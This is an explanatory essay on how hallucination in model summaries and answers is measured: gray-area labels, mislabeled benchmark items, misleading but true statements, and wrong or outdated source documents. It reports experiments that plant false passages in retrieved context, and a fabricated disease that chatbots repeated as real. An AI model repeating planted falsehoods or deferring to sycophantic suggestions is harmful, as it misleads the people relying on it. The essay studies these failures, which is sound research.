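Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, VeriGray, that puts such sentences in a separate class. In their definitions, *s* is a sentence from a summary, *D* is the document, and *E* is knowledge of the world from outside *D*. *E* excludes knowledge of language, such as what words mean, because nobody can read a document without it. The definitions assume that *D* and *E* never contradict each other.

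| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* entails *s*, and every event, relation or state in *s* has an equivalent in *D* | The summary paraphrases a report about the opening of a jet's flight recorder |
| Implicitly supported | *D* entails *s*, but *s* is not explicitly supported | Article: a city got the 2021 athletics championships without a bidding process, as Osaka did for 2007. Summary: this is not the first time |
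| Contradicting | *D* entails that *s* is false | Article: José Aldo is defending his title for the eighth time. Summary: his challenger is |
| Fabricated | *D* neither entails nor contradicts *s*, and *D* together with *E* does not entail it | Article: five holes-in-one in a day equaled a record. Summary: one golfer tied the record with two |
| Out-dependent | *D* alone does not entail *s*, but *D* together with *E* does | Nicklaus has won the Masters six times |
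| Ambiguous | *s* or *D* has several readings, which put *s* in different classes | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", where the article dates the protests but not the move |
| No-fact | *s* states no fact | "Would you like to learn more?" |

With these classes, annotators only have to notice that the sentence requires outside knowledge and find a reliable page that supplies it. They don't have to guess what a typical reader knows about golf.

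Drawing the boundaries still requires judgment. A golf glossary might define "to win a green jacket" as winning the Masters, in which case the claim about Nicklaus follows from the article plus knowledge of language and is implicitly supported. Whether a claim is labeled out-dependent or fabricated depends on how hard annotators search, since they will label a true detail fabricated if they fail to confirm it.

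Finding the right knowledge can also take expertise. A comment under Reiter's post on defining hallucination gives a medical example. If a patient's record lists type 1 diabetes, a summary may add that the patient depends on insulin, even if the record doesn't mention insulin. If the record lists type 2 diabetes, the same addition is a hallucination. An annotator without medical training could easily get either case wrong.

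### How many sentences need outside knowledge?

VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. Ding and colleagues took the documents and some of the summaries from an older benchmark, FaithBench, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The annotators, two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI, first had to pass a quiz on difficult cases. They had to cite a reliable web page to label a sentence out-dependent. To label one unfaithful, they had to give evidence from the document and explain their reasoning. A second annotator then reviewed each label. Finally, five language models judged the sentences that were not labeled out-dependent or ambiguous, and the annotators rechecked any label that a model disagreed with.

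On average, the document supported 74% of the sentences, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% were fabricated or contradicted the document, about 9% were out-dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The document therefore settled most sentences, but the share it left undecided is large compared with the error rates of good models. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, and another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. An evaluator who counts out-dependent and ambiguous sentences as hallucinations would report a rate of about 22% for GPT-5, and one who accepts them would report about 6%. These rates may be higher than in everyday summaries, because FaithBench was built from passages whose summaries were hard for automatic detectors to classify.

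Ding and colleagues also tested whether detectors could reproduce the labels. In the main comparison, they left out the sentences labelled out-dependent, ambiguous or no-fact, and merged the remaining labels into two, faithful and unfaithful.

| Detector | Share of unfaithful sentences it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with the web pages the annotators had saved | 72% | 75% |
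| GPT-5 | 71% | 70% |
| Lynx 70B | 39% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21% | 90% |

GPT-5 probably had some advantage here. It was one of the five models whose disagreements sent sentences back to the annotators, so the annotators may have changed some labels in its favor.

The general-purpose models did worst on the classes this comparison left out. They recognized few of the out-dependent and ambiguous sentences, and they mostly labeled the out-dependent ones faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models use information from training without detecting that it isn't in the document. A judge model trained on text about golf, for example, would interpret "green jacket" as a golf fan would. Giving GPT-5 the saved web pages made its out-dependent labels more precise but did not help it find more out-dependent sentences. Judge models will therefore tend to accept additions that a strict human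 reader would reject, which lowers the measured hallucination rates.

Their judgments were much more reliable for close paraphrases. Given the saved pages, GPT-5 labeled over 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated. A company could accept such sentences automatically and have people check the rest.

### "Benign" and "questionable" hallucinations

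Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had already tried to label the gray area. They call a clear hallucination *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. They call a passage *questionable* if it isn't clearly a hallucination and the verdict may depend on whom you ask. All other hallucinations are *unwanted*.

Eleven annotators, most of them experts in hallucination detection, labeled summaries by ten models. Each summary received the label of its worst passage. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for the clear cases (faithful summaries and unwanted hallucinations). It was 0.68 when benign hallucinations counted as faithful, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. When they had worked alone, agreement was in some cases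 as low as 0. Bao and colleagues attribute this to how easily even professionals miss hallucinations, so much of the early disagreement probably came from oversight.

The gray labels affect which models look best.

| | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (7th) |
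| Phi-3-mini | 64% (7th) | 74% (7th) | 79% (5th) |

Each model has only about 60 summaries, so the swap between the two GPT models means little. Claude's fall is more substantial. In 21% of its summaries, the worst fault was a benign hallucination, an addition that is true and possibly welcome. When the evaluator counted these additions as faults, Claude ranked below Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model that made more unwanted errors.

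Ding and colleagues object that "benign" and "questionable" are too vague to apply consistently, and they list labels in FaithBench that they consider mistaken. For example, an article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gives the year as 2014. All the annotators called this consistent with the article, although working out the year requires knowing when the prize began.

Another of their corrections is less convincing. An article reports that Turkey says a Russian jet "ignored warnings to leave its airspace", and a summary says Turkey claimed the jet ignored warnings to leave *Syrian* airspace. FaithBench's annotators unanimously called this an unwanted hallucination. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because "its" has more than one possible reading, but Turkey was surely talking about its own airspace. Even with precise definitions, annotators still have to decide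 how far-fetched a reading can be before they should ignore it.

Annotators can help identify unclear cases by saying when they are unsure. In *AmbiFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) had at least five crowd workers judge whether a passage supported a claim. *VeriTrail* (2025) reports that these workers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.55 on claims they felt certain about and 0.21 on claims where they indicated uncertainty. Agreement among *VeriTrail*'s own annotators also dropped, to 0.38, on claims where at least one of them was unsure. People can evidently sense many of the cases on which others will disagree with them. But agreement was only moderate even on the *AmbiFC* claims that workers felt certain about, so an annotator's confidence does not guarantee that a label is reliable.

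### Ambiguous and mislabeled items in existing benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no label for unclear cases, so their annotators must choose between supported and unsupported. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for the effects of this forced choice in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, each pairing a document with a statement. Four language models judged every pair, and a judge model checked their reasoning wherever a verdict differed from the benchmark's label. In 344 examples, a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that seemed sound.

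Two of the researchers inspected each of these examples. At first they agreed on only 52%. After a second round to catch their own mistakes, they classed 159 as ambiguous and 117 as mislabeled, and found the model clearly wrong in only 68. About 16% of the whole collection was ambiguous or mislabeled. Seo and colleagues warn against applying this figure to the original benchmarks, because they had balanced the sample and inspected only the suspicious cases. They had also first removed about 42% of the statements, mostly because a reader could not tell what the statements referred to, as in "The band will be inducted anyway."

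They sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause of the ambiguity:

- **Context (38%)**: the document gives incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the statement has a full name.
- **Language (30%)**: a word or sentence has several reasonable readings. A betting company said of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant," and a summary reports that the company apologized.
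- **Knowledge (20%)**: the reader needs a fact from elsewhere, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
- **Numbers (10%)**: the verdict depends on rounding, for instance whether 1,000.3 supports "1,000".

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and compared the models' macro-F1 scores before and after. The comparison included MiniCheck, a small model trained to check statements against documents.

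| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

Before the corrections, the small specialist appeared to be a better checker than OpenAI's o1. The corrected ranking is more plausible, but the correction procedure favored it. Seo and colleagues looked for mistakes only where at least one of four large general models disagreed with the label. If MiniCheck disagreed with a wrong label but all four large models agreed with it, nobody inspected the example. The researchers excluded those four models from the comparison to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably makes similar judgments.

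The same selection helps explain why models did so badly on the ambiguous examples when scored against the original labels. An example could enter this set only if a strong model had rejected its label, so models similar to those four were bound to score poorly. MiniCheck scored 31, o1 scored 9, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models overall, beat o1 with 14. Seo and colleagues suggest another explanation, that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases, which may also be true.

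### True statements that mislead

In all of these cases, people disagree about whether the document supports a sentence. A sentence can also be fully supported and still leave readers with a false belief. Reiter gives an example from a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts." Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. An evaluator who checks each claim against the box score will find both sentences supported, even though most readers will think Thomas played for the Grizzlies.

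*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) explains how a sentence can be literally compatible with the facts but misleading. Readers of "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" usually infer that the fight came before the decision, and often that it was a reason for it. They would be misled if John had decided before the fight. The paper criticizes fact-checking systems that translate text into formal logic and accept whatever follows from trusted premises. Such a system would accept the sentence, because in standard logic "A and B" is true whenever A and B are both true, whichever happened first.

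Leaving something out can also mislead. Suppose a hotel's fact sheet lists a pool and a sauna and adds that the sauna is closed until March. A chatbot tells a January guest, "The hotel has a pool and a sauna." The sheet supports both claims, but the guest will wrongly expect to be able to use the sauna. *RCMN* (2026), a study of influential public messages, found that most misleading cases involved omission, exaggeration, unsupported inference, or facts given the wrong context or source, rather than outright fabrication. Language models may mislead in different proportions, but the finding shows that a check for fabrication can miss many misleading statements.

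Reiter would count any statement as a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something untrue, even if the statement is literally true. This fits the reason people worry about hallucinations, since the guest is equally disappointed whether the chatbot made up the sauna or left out that it was closed. But the evaluator then has to predict what readers will infer. A basketball fan who knows which team Thomas plays for won't be misled, while almost any omission could mislead somebody.

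*RCMN* suggests comparing the interpretation that a message encourages with the one that the evidence warrants. For a chatbot, an evaluator could show people the answer, ask them what they now believe, and check those beliefs against the document. The evaluator would then have evidence of how readers interpret the answer instead of having to guess, but would need to recruit those readers.

### Would stricter guidelines remove the disagreement?

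Some disagreements between annotators come from loose instructions, and a stricter rulebook would fix them. *VERISCORE* (2024), which presents a method for checking long answers, traces the disagreements on nine claims in a small study of human labels to four causes. Annotators misread something, such as a name; struggled with long, complex claims; overlooked evidence that supported a claim only indirectly; or interpreted the wording differently, for instance when a claim had "can" and the evidence had "could". Training, shorter claims and a second look can reduce the first three problems, because in those cases there is a right answer that somebody missed. A rule about "can" and "could" would make the labels consistent, but whoever writes the rule has to choose a reading.

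A stricter relabeling of RAGTruth, a widely used set of annotated model answers, mixes both kinds of change. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the new labels marked 3,540 additional passages as hallucinated. Some were plain errors the original annotators had missed. For example, a source reported that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and a model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". But about a quarter of the new labels were for inferences stated as fact or for the model's use of prior knowledge. Many of these may be additions like Nicklaus's Masters wins, which the original annotators could have read and reasonably accepted.

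Seo and colleagues show that changing only the prompt can greatly change which statements a model accepts as supported. In one prompt, they told models that a document could support a statement by strongly implying it, without stating it explicitly. In another, they told models to use only information in the document and included nine worked examples. Of the statements that were ambiguous because they required outside knowledge, o1 accepted 84% under the looser prompt and 53% under the stricter one. The stricter prompt also raised o1's score on the unambiguous examples from 85.4 to 88.7, so it did help with ordinary mistakes. But the change on the ambiguous statements can't count as an improvement or a decline, because Seo and colleagues had set those statements aside for having no clear label.

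A complete ban on outside knowledge is also hard to state. Seo and colleagues give "Christmas is in December" as an example of common sense that some people might still be unsure of. If a hotel's fact sheet says that the restaurant closes for Christmas, most guests in London would accept "The restaurant closes in December" as a fair restatement. A guest in Belgrade might not, because the Serbian Orthodox Church celebrates Christmas on January 7. Allowing the inference would sometimes mean approving a wrong date, but a rule against it would exclude many harmless answers.

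Ding and colleagues also settle some cases by rule. Their guidelines treat quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state the quoted claim as fact. If an article reports that a named engineer called a bridge safe, "The bridge is safe" counts as supported. If the source is anonymous, the summary has to convey uncertainty. Treating clearly sourced quotations as reliable makes labeling quicker, but it conflicts with their definition of support, because the engineer's statement does not entail that the bridge is safe.

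Even a clear rule has no effect if annotators don't follow it. Under the usual rule for faithfulness, a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models score summaries sentence by sentence, then compared people's overall labels with the lowest sentence score and with the average. For a summary with one unsupported sentence out of three, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67. In one of the four collections, people's labels were closer to the average whichever model did the scoring. In 40% of the summaries in that collection that people had called faithful, every model flagged at least one sentence. A reviewer checked 28 of the flagged sentences and found 22 unfaithful.

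The evidence from the other collections is weaker. In two of them, the average fitted better for only three of the five models. In the last one, HaluEval, it fitted better for all five, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as the annotator, so this result may reveal little about how people judge summaries. The benchmarks had also converted labels from several schemes into yes or no, which could explain some of the leniency. Still, some annotators evidently approved summaries that were mostly right, and readers of the benchmark could not learn this from the published rule.

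*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting ambiguous summaries aside before scoring the rest. One example mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source article supports the summary if the phrase refers to Trump's comments on climate change and to Brexit itself, but not if it means that he commented on both. Filtering out such summaries protects annotators from being marked wrong for choosing one of two reasonable readings, but a user who reads the sentence still has to choose between them.

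Removing every sentence that requires outside knowledge would lose more information, because it would exclude up to 16% of GPT-5's sentences in VeriGray. If these sentences are reported separately instead, a sports website could accept the claim about Nicklaus, while a law firm that wants every statement traceable to a file could use the same labels to reject the equivalent claim about a contract.

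## What does the score mean when the documents are wrong, outdated or opinions?

Even if annotators agreed on which sentences a document supports, the document could still be wrong. Suppose a hotel moved breakfast from seven to eight last month, but nobody updated the fact sheet. A chatbot that tells a guest "Breakfast starts at seven" is faithful to the sheet, but the guest arrives an hour early.

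A claim can have support or lack it, and it can be true or false, which gives four combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the sheet | "The hotel has 40 rooms" | "Breakfast starts at seven" |
| Not supported by the sheet | "Breakfast starts at eight" | "The hotel has a rooftop pool" (it has none) |

A faithfulness test counts the unsupported claims in the bottom row as hallucinations, but the false claims in the right-hand column are the ones that harm the guest. Only the invented pool is in both. The test passes the *supported falsehood* that breakfast starts at seven and penalizes the *unsupported truth* that it starts at eight. The Lynx paper accepts the first of these errors, since it lets a wrong answer pass if it agrees with the context.

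The hallucination rate is the share of unsupported claims, true or false. The error rate is the share of false claims, supported or not. Unsupported falsehoods count in both, so they cancel out when we subtract one from the other:

hallucination rate − error rate = share of unsupported truths − share of supported falsehoods

If the documents contain no errors and the model adds no true details of its own, both terms on the right are zero and the hallucination rate equals the error rate. Otherwise the hallucination rate can be higher or lower than the error rate.

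### A more accurate model with a worse score

Suppose 5% of the claims in a set of documents are wrong. One model copies the documents exactly. A second corrects half of the errors and changes nothing else. A third corrects all of the errors.

| | Hallucination rate | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 0% | 5% |
| Corrects half of the errors | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Corrects every error | 5% | 0% |

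The test ranks the models in reverse order. For the model that corrects half of the errors, the test flags only true claims and passes all the false ones, even though the two rates happen to match. Counting only contradicted claims doesn't help, because a correction contradicts the document. Training a model on this score would teach it to stop making corrections.

The ranking is right if most of a model's changes are mistakes. Suppose the documents make 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a model changes 100 of the claims. If 25 of the changes fix errors and 75 replace something true with something false, the model leaves 25 errors and adds 75, so its hallucination rate and its error rate are both 10%. A faithfulness score is therefore a good guide to accuracy when the documents are much more reliable than the model's changes.

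Documents also become wrong when the facts change and nobody updates them. If 1% of the facts in a hotel's files change each month, about 6% of the files' claims will be out of date after six months. A chatbot that keeps giving the same answers will keep the same faithfulness score while its answers become less accurate.

Documents retrieved from the web often conflict. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly a quarter of web-retrieved contexts contain conflicting information. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) cites a study in which 57% of web queries returned contradictory paragraphs. If two factual statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and a chatbot that repeats a false one will pass a check against the document it came from.

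### What models do with a planted falsehood

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested how models respond to false documents, using 3,629 questions about dated news events, such as whom Joe Biden picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three short news-style passages. One supported the right answer (Xavier Becerra), one supported a false answer (Julian Castro), and one left the question open. Each model also answered without a passage, which showed what it already knew.

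The main comparison was between two prompts. "Baseline" told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. "Verify" told it to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and to base its answer primarily on the passage. The results below are for 1,827 questions about events before the models' training cutoff.

| | Gave the planted answer: Baseline | Gave the planted answer: Verify | Correct with a true passage: Baseline | Correct with a true passage: Verify |
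|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 34% | 87% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 75% | 92% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 87% | 77% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 92% | 84% | 66% |

Verify made every model worse with both true and false passages. A check for coherence can't catch a false passage about Castro that is fluent and consistent. When the passage was true, the models often declined to answer. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers, 536 of them because it abstained.

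When the passage is false, it supports the planted wrong answer and not the right one. A faithfulness test would therefore count GPT-5.1's change from 43% to 75% as an improvement.

Lai and Huang then tested whether the harm came from the checking or from the instruction to prioritize the passage. They used 902 questions about events from after the models' training. A prompt that told models to prioritize the passage, without asking for a check, raised adoption of the planted answer in all five models tested this way. Adoption was lower under Verify than under that prompt. For o4-mini, the rate was 82% under Baseline, 97% under the prompt without a check and 96% under Verify. The instruction about which source to prefer seems to have caused most of the harm, though the prompts also differed in wording.

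A small follow-up suggests that models don't reliably identify the conflict even when asked about it. Lai and Huang took 31 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly without a passage and under Baseline, but wrongly under Verify. In one example of this kind of error, o4-mini correctly gave October 14, 2025 as the date Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, but switched to the passage's date in 2028. They asked the model to state what it knew, say whether the passage agreed, and then answer. In 27 of the 31 cases, it gave the planted answer without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict. Since they selected questions on which the model had already failed, this result doesn't show how often this happens in general.

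A prompt that warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to prefer its own knowledge worked much better. It recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with the planted ones under Verify, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point from Baseline. But this prompt can't help much with events missing from the model's training data. On the 902 recent questions, o4-mini still gave the planted answer 75% of the time.

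No person checked the labels in this study. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and judged the answers, and a second model gave the same label in 92% of a sample chosen to include equal numbers of each label. Some errors probably remain, but they are unlikely to explain differences of 30 or 50 points.

### Is repeating a false document a hallucination?

Setiawan studied three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, that can run on a single consumer graphics card. Each question came with five passages. In the misleading version, a program changed the one passage that contained the right answer, replacing that answer with a wrong one of the same type. For example, it replaced the singer's name "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in one passage. The other four passages did not contain the answer, so nothing in the context exposed the swap. Setiawan counted a response as correct only if the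 model declined to answer.

When a prompt told the models to decline if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions for which the evidence was missing, but 41.6% of the questions with a misleading passage. Asking them to reason step by step about the evidence lowered the latter figure only to 37.8%. The models were checking whether the passages contained an answer, and the misleading passages contained one.

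Setiawan tried five ways of getting the models to decline. Across all five, the models answered misleading questions 2,350 times, in about 29% of trials. In 59.6% of these answers they repeated the planted name or date, and in 4.3% they gave the right answer. Setiawan labels the remaining 36.2%, which were wrong in some other way, as "hallucination". But Setiawan also reports a rate called "Hallucination-when-Should-Abstain", which includes every answer to a misleading question, even a correct one.

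The same 2,350 answers can therefore have very different hallucination rates:

| What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers other than the planted one | 36% |
| Answers that the passages do not support | about 40% |
| False answers | 96% |
| Any answer, because the model should have declined | 100% |

The 40% includes the correct answers, which a faithfulness test would flag, and excludes the planted ones, which the test would pass. The figure is correct only if the passages support none of the other wrong answers.

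Misleading text lowers accuracy less in newer and larger models, at least when they can work out the answer without it. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, wrote four versions of each of 1,000 reasoning questions: one with no added context, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text. The misleading hint lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 96.0% to 86.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 96.9% to 84.5%. The accuracy of Seed 1.8, another recent model, fell further, from 93.3% to 56.7%.

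Sun and colleagues argue that resisting misleading hints is the wrong goal on its own, because correct hints raised all three models' scores to over 98%. A model that ignored all context would do very well on misleading hints but get no benefit from correct ones. When they trained a small Llama model only on examples with misleading hints, it became slightly harder to mislead, but its accuracy with correct hints fell sharply. Training on a balanced mix of all four versions prevented the drop.

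### An invented disease

False documents also reach chatbots outside experiments with planted passages. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, where studies appear without peer review.

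Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". The papers include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and list the Lord of the Rings among their funders, and at least one contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

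Smithsonian magazine reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to excessive blue light. Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, which makes it easier for a chatbot to find the fake papers. When Osmanovic Thunström only described symptoms, chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time.

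She designed the experiment to show how web text enters models' training data. But the first replies came within weeks of the first blog post, faster than developers usually train and release a model, so some of the chatbots probably found the material by searching. If so, Gemini's statement about blue light was a supported falsehood, and an evaluator given the preprint as trusted context would have passed it.

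The result would also depend on how much of the preprint the evaluator saw. The whole paper doesn't support the claim that bixonimania exists, because it includes a statement that everything in it is made up. But RAG systems usually retrieve short passages, and a passage from the introduction could support the claim without containing the disclaimer. A similar mistake occurred in 2024, when a search engine's output included advice to put glue in pizza sauce. Pham Van and Tran point out that this advice was faithful to a retrieved page, which was a joke on a forum.

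*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, later cited one of the bixonimania preprints. It appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which has since retracted it. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made bixonimania seem more real to the chatbots. Readers of the journal article also would not have seen the clues that the condition was invented, such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise. An evaluator who required support from two documents could have counted both the preprint and the article, although the article was only repeating the preprint.

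### Why trust the document anyway?

The best practical argument for relying on documents is that they are often newer than the model's training data. Lai and Huang also asked six models about 1,802 events from after their training. Without a passage, the models answered only 1% to 10% of the questions correctly. With a true passage, under Baseline, they answered 72% to 87% correctly. A model that rejected everything it hadn't learned in training would lose almost all of this improvement. But when the passage was false, the same models gave the planted answer 72% to 94% of the time.

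Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge whether a model was right to change its answer by the evidence it had at the time, not by whether the new answer is true. A doctor who relies on a reputable laboratory's report isn't being careless if the laboratory mixed up two samples. Similarly, a chatbot that has only an outdated fact sheet has no evidence that the hotel changed its breakfast hours, so it would be unfair to fault it for giving the old ones.

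This defends the chatbot, but the answer is still false, and the guest still arrives at the wrong time. Whoever runs the chatbot needs to know how often that happens, even if the person who maintains the fact sheet is at fault.

The argument also doesn't cover every case, because a model's evidence includes what it already knows. Shapira and colleagues say that a useful model should weigh a claim against its prior knowledge and the source's credibility. A model that has never heard of an event can reasonably believe a plausible report about it. It is harder to justify the hundreds of planted answers that GPT-5.1 gave to questions it had answered correctly under Baseline, where it was given the same false passages.

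Making models more skeptical can also make them less willing to use good evidence. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models multiple-choice questions, along with a suggested answer attributed either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as a textbook or an expert. For half of the questions, the model had initially been wrong and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts meant to make the models defer less to users also made them less willing to accept the trustworthy source's answers. An evaluator would therefore prefer Opus 5 when testing only resistance to false suggestions, but Sonnet 5 when testing only the use of good evidence.

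### When does it pay to defer?

Suppose a document is right 95% of the time, a model's memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Multiplying the probabilities shows how likely each of the four combinations of right and wrong is.

| | Memory right | Memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document right | 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% | 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% |
| Document wrong | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% | 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% |

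Exactly one of the two, the document or the memory, is right in 19% + 4% = 23% of cases. The document is right in 19/23 of those, or about 83%. The two can also conflict when both are wrong. If they always do, the document is right in 19/24 of all conflicts, or about 79%.

In general, if the document is right with probability *d* and the memory with probability *m*, the share of these one-sided conflicts that the document wins is

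*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *d*)]

This is more than half exactly when *d* is greater than *m*, so a model that can't tell conflicts apart should follow whichever source is more reliable overall. Always following the document gives 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for memory. A model that picked the right source whenever either was right would reach 99%. The 4-point gap between 95% and 99% consists of supported falsehoods that the model had the knowledge to avoid, but avoiding them would lower its faithfulness score.

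The assumption of independence often fails, because a model may have learned an error from the same website that the system later retrieves. Suppose both sources are wrong in 4% of cases instead of 1%, with the same overall reliability. The document is then right and the model's memory wrong in 16% of cases, and the reverse is true in 1%, so the document is right in 94% of the conflicts in which one source is right. Shared errors strengthen the case for deferring to the document when the two conflict, but they make agreement between the document and the model weaker evidence that a claim is true.

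The 80% is also an average, and a model's accuracy can vary widely between questions. A model may be almost certain who won a famous election and have no idea when a small hotel serves breakfast. If the document is still right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the result depends heavily on how reliable the model's memory is for the particular question.

| Memory is right | Document is right, when exactly one of them is |
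|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 99% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 16% |

A rule that always trusts the document is excellent for the breakfast hours and poor for the election.

### Weighing the two sources

Pham Van and Tran propose that a system should weigh the document against the model's memory for each question. When the two conflict, the odds that the document is right rather than the memory are the odds before looking at the case, multiplied by how strongly the evidence in that case favors the document.

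In the example where the document is 95% reliable and the model's memory is 80% reliable, the starting odds are 19 to 4 in favor of the document, or 4.75. Now suppose the model gives the same answer six times out of six when asked without the document, and that this happens ten times as often in conflicts where the memory is right as in those where the document is right. The odds fall to 0.475, so the document has about a 32% chance of being right, and the system should use the answer from memory.

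The size of a disagreement can't replace this kind of evidence. A document that strongly contradicts a model's memory might be correcting a mistake or introducing one. The AdaCAD method gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran tested it on 267 cases in which the document was wrong and the model had known the right answer. With AdaCAD, the model answered wrongly in 70% of them, compared with 20% when used normally. When the documents were right, AdaCAD did better than any other method they tested.

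They also prove that no fixed rule is best in every case. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining scores 0. If a share *π* of documents are right, always following the document scores an average of 2*π* − 1 points per question. Always following a memory that is right 80% of the time scores an average of 0.6. Following the document is therefore better when *π* is above 0.8, and following memory is better when it is below. Someone who knows *π* can choose the better rule.

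The paper's system takes *π* as a setting. Before answering, the model writes short notes from memory, once normally and five times with some randomness. A small network estimates how reliable each note is, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reports what the document contains and what it recalls from memory. Finally, a separate program picks an answer, or declines if none is more than 50% likely to be right.

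To test the system, Pham Van and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE. Each question appears with correct facts from a knowledge graph, with a needed fact missing, with a false fact in its place, or with both the true and the false fact. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, against 29.4 for the best existing method, and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, against 27.5.

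The advantage was less consistent on other tests. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the system with Llama scored −29.1. That was better than most of the alternatives, but a method that ignored the documents and declined 62% of the questions scored −9.5. The system's probability estimates were badly overconfident on this test, averaging 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the Qwen model's memory was usually wrong, the system did worse than answering from the document.

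Someone also has to supply *π*. For a company's own files, this means checking a sample of them against the facts, which is the work evaluators avoid by trusting the document. Checking a sample is still much less work than checking every answer, and the company would also learn how many false claims its faithfulness score misses because the documents support them.

### When the documents are opinions

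Chatbots also search reviews and forum posts, which are mostly opinions. If two guests can disagree about a breakfast without either being wrong, their reviews may contain no falsehood for an evaluator to find. But what the guests wrote is a matter of fact, and a chatbot can misreport it.

Suppose ten reviews mention a hotel's breakfast, and eight praise it while two call it cold. A chatbot retrieves only the two complaints and answers, "Reviewers found the breakfast cold." Both retrieved reviews support this, so the answer has a hallucination rate of 0%, even though most reviewers liked the breakfast. If the chatbot retrieved all ten reviews, it could still mislead a guest by mentioning only the complaints.

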